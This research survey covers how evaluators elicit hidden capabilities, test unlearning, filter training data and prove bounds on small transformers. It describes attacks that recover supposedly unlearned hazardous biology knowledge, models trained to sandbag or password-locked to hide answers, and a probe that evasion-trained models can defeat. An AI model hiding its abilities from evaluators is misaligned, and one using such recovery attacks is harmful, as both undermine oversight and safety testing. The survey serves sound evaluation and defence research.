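More samples don't help if the prompt doesn't elicit the ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this in small image generators. They trained the models on 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for the missing combination, a small blue circle. The prompts were lists of numbers that specified colour and size.

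In some of the five training runs, the model could draw small blue circles almost perfectly from ordinary prompts after about 8,000 steps. In the others, it never did. Park and colleagues then tested copies of the models saved earlier in training, using two other methods. They either added or subtracted the component of the internal state that represented a concept such as "blue", or asked for a more intense colour than usual, which they call overprompting. Both methods worked in every run from about step 6,000.

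The steering methods failed on copies from before about step 6,000, so they needed something that the models had learned by then. This suggests that steering did not supply the ability itself, which heavy fine-tuning can do. The researchers also put the prompt-processing part of a finished model into earlier copies, which began to succeed at about the same stage as with steering. The models apparently learned to combine size and colour before they learned to connect the prompt to that ability.

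When Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of celebrities, the connection never formed. The missing combination was a woman wearing a hat. Ordinary prompts didn't produce it at any point in 2 million training steps, but steering did from about step 500,000. An evaluator who relied on prompts would have missed the ability for about 1.5 million steps.

Park and colleagues contrast this with grokking, because the circuit in the addition network grew gradually, whereas the ability to combine concepts seemed to appear suddenly even inside the model. Their evidence for suddenness is weaker than their evidence for the delay, because they scored images by whether a classifier recognised the right size and colour, and this kind of accuracy score could hide gradual progress here too. The agreement between the two methods before step 6,000 is also limited evidence that the ability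 was absent. Both methods strengthened a concept already in the prompt, so both could have missed an ability that needed a different kind of intervention.

### Signs of the same thing in language models

Researchers have since looked for similar gaps in language models. In the single-author preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If a text has already contained "Kestrel 47", a model with this ability predicts "47" after the next "Kestrel". The usual mechanism uses two attention heads, the transformer components that carry information between positions. One head records which token came before each position, and a later head uses these records to find the previous occurrence of the current token.

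Several developers have published copies of their models from different stages of training, so Howe could check when each part appeared. In OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first head was clearly present after a billion training tokens, but the model predicted repeated text no better than other text. By the next available copy, at 21 billion tokens, it could continue repeated sequences. The order was the same in seven series of models from three families.

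This differs from the addition network, whose circuit was already working but hidden by the memorised answers. In the Pythia models, where Howe also measured the second head, that head had barely begun to form when the first was already strong. A test that found no induction at that stage was correct for the model tested, but its result would not have held for the next copy.

Howe also tried to predict when induction would appear, which Nanda and colleagues could not do for the jump they studied. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point, the first head formed a median of 975 steps before induction, about 15 percent of the run. A prediction rule fixed in advance gave an interval that contained the true time in 19 of 20 runs on two new set-ups.

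The rule failed when Howe designed a language in which the first head was useful for another purpose. It gave false alarms in all ten runs where induction couldn't form. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a slight improvement in copying. One component of a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the rest will form. In separate experiments on grokking, a measure that required no knowledge of the mechanism initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a confirmation test, partly because it reacted to runs that never learned the general solution.

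*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the internal directions that models of up to 13 billion parameters use to represent different tasks. It finds that tasks with similar directions improve along similar curves during training, which made it possible to predict progress on some tasks without testing the models on them. The method requires known curves for similar tasks, so it would be least useful for an ability unlike any that researchers already track.

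The closest counterpart to Park and colleagues' steering is a study of reasoning, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues compared models trained to reason at length with their base models. They divided the reasoning into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result or going back to try something else, and found a direction for each type that pushes the base model towards it. The base model then wrote the solution. Where the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

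Steering only around 5 to 12 percent of tokens closed about 76 percent of the gap in mathematics scores between four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning and their base models. An ordinary test of those base models would have missed much of what they could do with a little guidance. The steering may have taught them some of this ability, though, because the researchers fitted the directions to the reasoning model's output and used that model to decide when to apply them. An evaluator with only the base model could not have run this test.

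For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, the same procedure closed only 11 percent of the gap, with almost none closed for the two smallest models and 15 to 20 percent for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that this training adds new mechanisms that the base models lacked. That is possible, but a failure to steer is as ambiguous as a failed probe, because a better set of directions might have closed more of the gap.

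*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives a reason for caution. Its experiments took a direction for backtracking from a base model's activations and added it to the reasoning model trained from that base, which then backtracked more often. Neither that direction nor one taken from the reasoning model had this effect when added to the base model. The base model had a representation related to backtracking but did not use it to backtrack. Venhoff and colleagues succeeded in steering a base model, perhaps because they optimised their directions by trial inside it instead of taking them directly from activations, which is the simpler method.

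## Unlearned models and models that never saw the data

Unlearning means training a finished model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Developers hope to use it on knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, especially before they publish a model's weights. They usually check the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security used as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report typical scores for the open model Zephyr-7B, which answered 64.4 percent of the biology questions correctly before unlearning and about 30 percent afterwards. Guessing would give 25 percent.

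A score near chance doesn't show whether the training removed the facts from the weights or only stopped the model from using them. Łucki and colleagues also trained a copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse such questions, and few people would claim that this kind of training erases the answers. Yet the copy's score, based on the answer letter it gave the highest probability, fell to 27.9 percent, slightly lower than after unlearning.

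### What RMU and NPO change

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on a model's activations. It uses two collections of text, one about the hazardous subject and one about harmless subjects. Let M(t) be the activations at a chosen layer for token t, M₀(t) the activations of the original model, u a fixed noise vector, and c and α constants. Training minimises

average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² on harmless text.

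The first term pushes the activations towards the same noise for all hazardous text, and the second keeps them as they were on everything else. A network can satisfy both by learning to recognise the hazardous subject and then distorting the activations. Łucki and colleagues found roughly this behaviour in a model that was very sensitive to keywords. Once it had detected a hazardous concept, it distorted the activations for every later token in the prompt. RMU also adjusts only some of the lower layers, so the other layers keep their original weights.

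Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) works on the output. If r is the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it, the loss for that answer is

(2/β) ln(1 + r^β),

where β is a constant. The loss falls as the answer becomes less probable. An older method, gradient ascent, pushes the log-probability down equally hard however low it already is, which tends to wreck the model. NPO's push has a strength of 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which starts at 1 and fades to zero as r falls. Łucki and colleagues added a second term that rewards correct answers on harmless subjects. Even so, the model lost 6 points on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, compared with 1 point for RMU.

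RMU's loss depends on activations and NPO's on answer probabilities. Neither loss measures what the weights contain, so training can reach a low loss while the facts remain stored.

### The Probe of Internal Recognition

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish a model that hides an answer from one that lacks it. The method is adapted from the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. Someone who recognises the true detail should respond to it more strongly than to the decoys.

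The Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR) looks for a similar difference in activations. The model reads a question with its answer options, and the probe takes the residual stream x at the last token of each option. From a set of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, Dingeto computes the direction

w = average of (x for the correct option − mean x for the decoys).

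On a new question, each option j gets the score rⱼ = w·xⱼ, and the highest-scoring option is the one the model "recognises". Fitting w on ten known questions worked about as well as fitting it on 160.

An auditor who doesn't have the correct answers can compare the recognised option with the one the model chose, using

D = (highest score) − (score of the chosen option).

Suppose the four options score 2.1, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.2, and the model picks the third. D is 2.5, which suggests that the model is hiding the first answer. If the scores are 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.0, the same choice gives a D of 0.1, and the model probably doesn't know the answer. When a question whose answer the model was hiding was compared with one it couldn't answer, D was larger for the hidden answer 72 percent of the time on a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform, and 89 percent of the time on a password-locked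 model from other researchers.

When Dingeto told eight models from five families to answer wrongly, PIR identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 on questions the models didn't know. The signal also remained in a model trained to hide its answers, but it nearly disappeared after unlearning.

| Model | Treatment | PIR accuracy | On unknown questions |
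|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Trained to underperform | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Password-locked | 0.93 | About 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Password lock hardened with circuit breaking | 0.90 | About 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Unlearned with RMU | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unlearned with RMU | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unlearned with NPO | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Before unlearning, the accuracy was 0.85 on both the Gemma and the Qwen model. On Zephyr-7B, it fell from 0.91 to 0.46 after RMU and to 0.51 after NPO. Dingeto describes the NPO result as a partial drop.

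Unlearning had not simply broken the probe. When Dingeto unlearned only computer security, accuracy on that subject fell to 0.34. The damage also spread to other subjects, but accuracy stayed higher there, falling from 0.91 to 0.68 for biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 for chemistry. There is also evidence that the model uses the direction PIR reads. Adding w at the tokens of a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions.

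Dingeto treats a probe reading at the unknown-item level as evidence that the knowledge has been erased, meaning that no prompt, password or trigger can recover it without changing the weights. Knowledge that can be recovered this way counts as concealed. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some erased knowledge. He also concedes that the probe can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge the model never had, and that a model trained to evade the probe can defeat it.

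### Recovering the answers

Łucki and colleagues tried several ways to recover the biology answers from Zephyr-7B, one of the models that Dingeto later tested PIR on. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Put an optimised string before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
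| Remove one direction per layer from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Delete 1 to 2.5 percent of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tune on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

The ten examples came from the harmless collection, so they could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand questions about hazardous biology. The first two attacks leave the weights unchanged, so any knowledge they recover must already have been stored there. For RMU, they recovered the original model's full score on this test. They recovered less for NPO, but fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples fully restored the score for all three kinds of model.

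These results conflict with Dingeto's classification of unlearning as erasure. The optimised string is a prompt, and it recovered most of the answers that RMU had supposedly erased, so by Dingeto's definition RMU had concealed them. PIR also seems to rank the two methods in the wrong order. On Zephyr-7B, its reading fell further after RMU than after NPO, but RMU was easier to undo. The comparison is loose because the two teams may not have used the same unlearned copies.

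The likely reason is that RMU trains a model to have uninformative activations on hazardous text, and PIR can read only those activations. Łucki and colleagues had the same trouble when they applied the model's final step to the residual stream at earlier layers to read off an answer. After RMU, even the best layer gave the right answer only 31.8 percent of the time. An activation reading at baseline therefore shows that the model did not compute an answer from this input in a form the probe can detect. The weights may still hold the fact, and a slightly different input or a small change to one layer may bring it back.

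Fine-tuning on irrelevant examples doesn't always undo unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested methods that, like RMU, push the activations on hazardous text in a chosen direction. Fine-tuning on a small number of relevant examples fully recovered the forgotten knowledge, but fine-tuning on irrelevant ones did not. Recovery with relevant examples is harder to interpret because they may have retaught the model the answers.

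### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to rule out this kind of reteaching. They define removal strictly. Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the resulting weights should not differ predictably depending on which year is correct. Formally, the mutual information between U(θ) and Y must be zero, where U is the unlearning process, θ the trained weights and Y the answer.

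That quantity can't be computed for a language model, so they estimate it with an attack. They take a set of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and make the model unlearn all of them. Then they fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the remaining 157. The fine-tuning can't teach the model the test answers, but it can undo a general suppression of such facts.

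They applied the attack to Llama 3 8B after three kinds of unlearning: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on harmless text, and training on wrong answers. In every case, the attack brought accuracy on the untouched facts back to at least 88 percent of what the original model scored after the same fine-tuning. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery because guessing alone scores 25 percent. If the original model scored 80 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 70, or roughly 83 percent of the original's margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge had still survived, and much of it survived even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on harmless questions fell to 25 percent.

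The result was different for facts that the model had only recently learned. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them. After two of the three unlearning methods, the attacked model got fewer than 35 percent of the test birthdays right, compared with 31 percent for a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and underwent the same attack. Unlearning may really have removed these facts, perhaps because fine-tuning had stored them only superficially. A developer who tests an unlearning method on facts added by fine-tuning may therefore overestimate how well it removes facts learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a huge collection of text.

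A failed attack doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that if a network hides each fact in a different place, training on some facts might not recover the others. They tried to build such a model by teaching it to withhold certain birthdays while still giving similar ones. The attack raised its accuracy on the withheld birthdays from 35 to 83 percent, which suggests the attack can work against deliberate hiding, but a hiding method that nobody designed might behave differently. The attack also needs facts that are independent of one another. It can't test whether a model has unlearned how to write code, because training on examples of code would itself teach the model to code.

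Newer methods have not clearly solved the problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on Llama-3.1-8B and found that models unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points on average. Some other unlearned models regained little, but only because unlearning had already ruined their general abilities. Across 11 models, those with larger internal changes tended to recover more (correlation 0.65), and the paper warns against treating a large internal change as a certificate of lasting removal. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method loses effectiveness under relearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method whose models relearn more slowly than those unlearned with NPO but still fall short of a model retrained without the data.

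*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why relearning works. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the directions along which activations vary most, and further training easily restores these. Changing the directions with less variation instead made relearning substantially harder. That would help a developer slow an attacker down, but it does not prove that the information is gone.

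### An old ability under a thin wrapper

When knowledge returns in a large model, researchers infer that it had been hidden. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) could examine the hiding more directly in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, because they knew what ability their networks had at the start. For some networks, they used a tool called Tracr to translate a short program, which counts how often a certain letter occurs in a string, directly into the weights of a transformer. They trained others to count from examples.

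They then fine-tuned the networks to count the letter b instead of a. In some versions of the experiment, every training string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by keeping its old counter and adding one. For a string with three a's and four b's, it would compute 3 + 1 = 4. On ordinary strings, such a network seems unable to count either letter properly, although its a-counter still works.

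The networks often took this shortcut. When networks that had learned to count from examples were fine-tuned with a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons let them count a's well again but made them worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. The compiled network, whose attention patterns are easy to interpret, still attended to the letter a after fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues call the added part a "wrapper" around the old ability. Larger learning rates could change the underlying computation, but only when the shortcut was unavailable.

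They also tested small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they used a model whose pretraining stories had no twists. The table shows the progress of this control and of a fine-tuned model that started from the same level.

| Share of stories with a twist | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
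|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

At the start, a model fine-tuned to avoid twists and the control are indistinguishable by a count of twists, but the fine-tuned model relearns much faster. The percentages are nearly all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only a few stories. The training loss is better evidence. It fell quickly in the fine-tuned models, to a level that the control never reached.

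This control started at the same score as the fine-tuned model but had no hidden ability. The auditing game had no such control. Deeb and Roger call the lack of such a baseline the main weakness of measuring relearning time. Creating one for a large model requires pretraining a second model without the data.

### Filtering the data before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models of this kind, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strongest filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list drawn from papers on hazardous biology, about 8 percent of the total. A second version used a classifier on part of the data to keep harmless documents that the term list had flagged. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The team trained each model, and an unfiltered one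 for comparison, on 550 billion tokens.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the WMDP biology questions, so a model can score well without any knowledge of biology. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model is never shown the options together and is scored by the probability it assigns to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

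The attack fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The models resisted it substantially, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on unwanted subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. If the filtered models had contained the facts in suppressed form, unrelated training might have made them accessible again, as the ten harmless examples did for RMU.

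Filtered models can still use knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Filtering had removed particular facts, but the models had still learned from the remaining data how to find answers in a scientific text. Circuit breaking blocked this use of the prompt, so combining the two defences helped. No combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

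How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. Someone who has already found the right paper could read it without a model's help. But a capable model with a search engine might find and combine papers that a novice could not, so even a true claim that the model doesn't know the material would offer little reassurance.

The experiment tested factual knowledge in fairly weak models, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that a different attack might have done better. They also note that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle could be getting good training material, since the WMDP collection and its questions reportedly cost over $200,000 to make.

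### What training history can establish

If a fact can't be guessed and nothing in the training data reveals it, no amount of prompting, steering or deleting neurons can extract it from the weights. This argument from training history doesn't depend on which inputs and methods evaluators tried, unlike a conclusion drawn from failed tests. The claim that GPT-2 can't process audio is based partly on the same kind of reasoning.

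It is hard to establish that a model never saw the relevant data. If a filter catches 99 percent of 100,000 relevant documents, 1,000 remain. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a dedicated part of the weights, which the developer can then delete. This method removed knowledge better than filtering when some documents were mislabeled, which shows that labeling errors make filtering less effective. Relevant sentences also appear in otherwise harmless documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data, and it filters individual tokens instead of whole documents.

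The argument is also weaker for skills than for facts. A model can't work out an arbitrary birthday from other birthdays, but it might work out a step in a laboratory procedure from general chemistry, or find a new security flaw using ordinary programming knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge from it, and filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering gave no consistent protection against harmful behaviour such as writing toxic text, perhaps because a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be abusive.

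For facts a model couldn't guess, a well-documented training history is better evidence of absence than a failed test of the finished model. For skills, the history is mainly a reason to expect the ability to be weak, and evaluators still have to try to elicit it. Training history and testing also work well together. For example, a developer could fine-tune an unlearned model and one trained on filtered data on the same material. If the unlearned model learned faster, it had probably kept some of what it was supposed to have unlearned.

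Slow relearning would be less informative. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also trained the model, at intervals during pretraining, to predict such text badly. To match an unfiltered model at one billion parameters, this model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. The filtered model already lacked medical knowledge, so the extra resistance must come from something that makes medicine harder to learn. Slow relearning can therefore result from the training method, and a developer could produce it in a model that still held the knowledge.

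Outside auditors can test a model but usually can't inspect its training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

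## Proofs of what a small transformer can do

An outside auditor who has a network's weights but not its training data could in principle certify what the network can do by proving a statement about every possible input. Researchers have proved such statements for some very small transformers.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Each number is a token from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of all possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92 percent.

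The simplest proof runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. It is exact and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each additional number in the sequence multiplies the possible inputs by 64. For twenty numbers, the same proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

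A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once. Gross and colleagues first prove that a program never returns a number above a network's true accuracy, whatever weights it receives, and then run it on a particular network. The mathematical argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the run. They reason about exact real numbers and leave rounding to later work, so a small gap remains between the theorem and the network as a computer runs it.

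### How the network finds the largest number

At the last position, the attention head gives each of the four tokens a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A token's score rises steadily with its size, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it. The head then raises the output score of each token's number in proportion to that token's weight.

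For the sequence (10, 12, 9, 7), these average figures give 12 about 90 percent of the weight, 10 about 8 percent, and the other two the rest, and the network answers 12. The sequence (11, 11, 12, 11) is harder, because 12 gets only 53 percent and the three 11s share 47 percent. Smaller influences, such as the direct path from the last token to the output and the position of each token, could then change the answer. Copying also fails for some numbers up to about 6, but that matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 percent of sequences.

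### A proof step by step

The most successful of the shorter proofs uses this knowledge to avoid testing most sequences. Take the sequence (20, 35, 50, 12), and ask whether the network could prefer some wrong answer r to 50. For each token, let s be its attention strength before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and let g be the amount by which copying it favours r over 50. Let d be the advantage that the direct path gives r. Ignoring position for the moment, the total advantage of r is

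d + (s₂₀g₂₀ + s₃₅g₃₅ + s₅₀g₅₀ + s₁₂g₁₂) / (s₂₀ + s₃₅ + s₅₀ + s₁₂).

Multiplying this by the denominator, which is positive, doesn't change its sign. Each token then contributes a separate amount, c = s(g + d), and the network prefers 50 to r if

c₂₀ + c₃₅ + c₅₀ + c₁₂ < 0.

The left side is the average of 2c₂₀ + c₅₀ + c₁₂ and 2c₃₅ + c₅₀ + c₁₂, which are the sums for the sequences (20, 20, 50, 12) and (35, 35, 50, 12). If 50 scores higher on both of those, it must also score higher on the original sequence. The proof therefore only needs to check "pure" sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.

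Position complicates this because it slightly changes the attention strengths and has a small effect of its own on the output. Testing every order would take too long, so the proof uses the worst case. It considers the repeated number where it gets the least attention and where it gets the most, and keeps the worse result. It also assumes the position effect on the output is as harmful as it could be at any position. There may be no real sequence this bad, so the proof may fail to certify some sequences that the network gets right.

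The last step is to count the sequences the proof certifies. Suppose the largest number is 50, the last is 12, and the other two are below 50. The 50 can go in any of the first three places, and there are 50² ways to fill the remaining two, which makes 7,500 sequences. If the pure sequences pass for 48 of the 50 smaller numbers, the proof certifies 3 × 48² = 6,912 of the 7,500. It counts the other 588 as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

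Repeating this for every combination takes about 179,000 checks instead of 16.8 million. Many checks share intermediate results, so the proof needs about 2²⁵ operations (34 million), roughly one four-millionth of the work of testing every input. The proof certifies an average accuracy of at least 95.3 percent.

### Shorter proofs give weaker bounds

That proof requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. To reduce this, Gross and colleagues had to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, so their shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest one and assume the worst case for the group. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

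| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Test pure sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Simplify both without multiplying out their matrices | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The operation counts in the lower rows are similar because these networks are small. With more possible tokens, the shorter proofs would save many more operations.

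A weak bound can come from the proof rather than the network. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f is roughly −y, g is roughly y, and y runs from 0 to 10. The sum is always close to zero, but the minimum of f alone is about −10, at y = 10, and the minimum of g alone is about 0, at y = 0. Adding these minima gives about −10 because they occur at different values of y. Subtracting the average of g at each y from g and adding it to f before taking the minima avoids most of this error. Without that correction, the 70.2 percent bound in the table falls to 34.9 percent, for the same networks and about the same amount of work.

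The proof by pure sequences also worked on longer inputs. For networks trained on five, ten and twenty numbers, it certified accuracies of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 percent, in under two minutes. Testing every possible input of twenty numbers would be impossible in practice.

Gross and colleagues also found that a better explanation of a network gives a better bound. Some of their proofs assume that a token's attention score depends only on its size. All the networks nearly fit this assumption, and those that fit it more closely tended to get tighter bounds from the same kind of proof. For one family of proofs, closeness of fit accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the bound.

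### Structureless error

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. When the researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looked like noise. They call the resulting errors structureless because they know of no pattern that would explain how the four remainders combine.

In the most closely studied network, the combined error changes the difference between two tokens' scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a token by one changes its score by about 7, so the actual error is at most about a quarter of that. But measuring the error exactly requires multiplying out the matrices, which takes more computation than a shorter proof allows. The shorter proof must bound the leftover parts separately and assume that they combine in the most harmful way.

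| How the proof bounds the error | Bound | In steps of token size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best shortcut without doing so | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the most that each matrix can stretch its input | 43 | 6 |
| Apply the shortcut one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

If the error could be as large as 14 steps, the proof can't rule out that the network attends more to 40 than to 50. A bound of 390 steps is useless, since there are only 64 tokens. In this network, replacing the best shortcut with the version that works one matrix at a time lowered the certified accuracy from 63.5 to 29.3 percent.

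The network is the same in each of these rows. The leftover parts don't in fact line up in the worst way, but Gross and colleagues have no short explanation of why they don't. They suspect that such explanations often don't exist, in which case the problem should get worse as errors pass through more layers.

### Proofs for a nonlinear layer

These networks had no MLP layers, the part of an ordinary transformer that applies a nonlinear function to the activations at each position. MLP layers are harder to summarise because a chain of purely linear layers can be combined into one matrix, but a nonlinear function between the layers prevents this.

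Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied an MLP layer in networks that add numbers modulo 59 and are similar to the addition network Nanda and colleagues had analysed. Earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes the outputs from the inputs. The layer has to double an angle, turning the cosine and sine of k(a + b)/2 into the cosine and sine of k(a + b).

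Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds most strongly at some angle φ and writes its output at almost exactly 2φ. Adding up the neurons for one frequency approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs from −π to π and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right side is the score that the network needs for answer c. Each neuron acts as one rectangle in the familiar method of estimating the area under a curve.

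The errors stay small because a rectangle can be wrong only by as much as the curve rises or falls across its width. The slope of this curve's nonlinear part never exceeds 2, so n evenly spaced neurons give a total error of at most 2π²/n. At the spacing the researchers measured for one frequency, this bound would be about 0.17, for a quantity that can be as large as 1.33. The real neurons are less evenly spaced, so their bound is looser.

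The proof works from the weights and angles, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Yip and colleagues set a modest target, counting a bound as meaningful if the error is smaller than the quantity itself. The proof also covers only the output of one layer, not the accuracy of the whole network. Still, it identifies a cause for an error that had looked structureless.

A failed proof can also expose a wrong explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) covers networks trained on a family of operations that includes modular addition. Explanations in two earlier papers had missed much of the internal structure of such networks. Its new explanation led to proofs for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to work as the explanation described.

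### From "can" to "cannot"

All the accuracy results so far are lower bounds on how often a network succeeds. Certifying that an ability is absent requires proving an upper bound. Gross and colleagues expect this to be straightforward for their networks. Most of their theorems already give bounds in both directions, and most of the others only require swapping minimum and maximum.

Useful upper bounds are probably harder to get than useful lower bounds, though the algebra may be easy. This is an inference from how the proofs work, and Gross and colleagues don't claim it. A proof of a lower bound can count every unsettled input as a failure, but a proof of an upper bound has to count every unsettled input as a success. If a network never finds the largest number, but a proof establishes failure on only 70 percent of inputs, the proof certifies only that the network succeeds at most 30 percent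 of the time.

For the same reason, unexplained parts of the network matter more when the goal is to prove that it can't do something. To prove that it can, a researcher needs to understand one circuit that does the task and show that the rest of the network doesn't interfere too much. Proving that it can't requires showing that no combination of its parts does the task, including the parts that look like noise.

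A lower bound on harmless behaviour limits any behaviour incompatible with it. If a network outputs the largest number on at least 95.3 percent of inputs, it gives some other answer on at most 4.7 percent. That is still up to about 790,000 inputs, and one is enough for a backdoor. The certified inputs are much safer than inputs from a random test, though, because the proof covers each of them individually, so the guarantee holds however often they appear in use.

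The method works for any behaviour that has a formal specification, such as "outputs the largest number", but it is hard to write one for a language model behaviour such as "gives useful help with a weapon". The proofs also apply to one fixed set of weights, so they would not cover fine-tuned copies.

### Estimates weaker than proof

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, has been looking for a rigorous way to do this. The basic idea is to presume that quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise.

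Suppose the unexplained part of a network's output is the sum of 100 terms, each either +1 or −1. In the worst case, they add up to 100. If they are independent, the sum is typically about 10 away from zero and exceeds 30 only about once in a thousand cases. A researcher who discovers that two of the terms always agree can revise the estimate. Wu and Hilton's method for estimating rare outputs from activations relied on a similar independence assumption.

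Such estimates would handle structureless error, because the terms of noise that nobody designed probably don't line up. But a backdoor's trigger could make the terms line up, as it could in Wu and Hilton's method, and the estimate would miss this unless the researcher noticed the connection between the terms.

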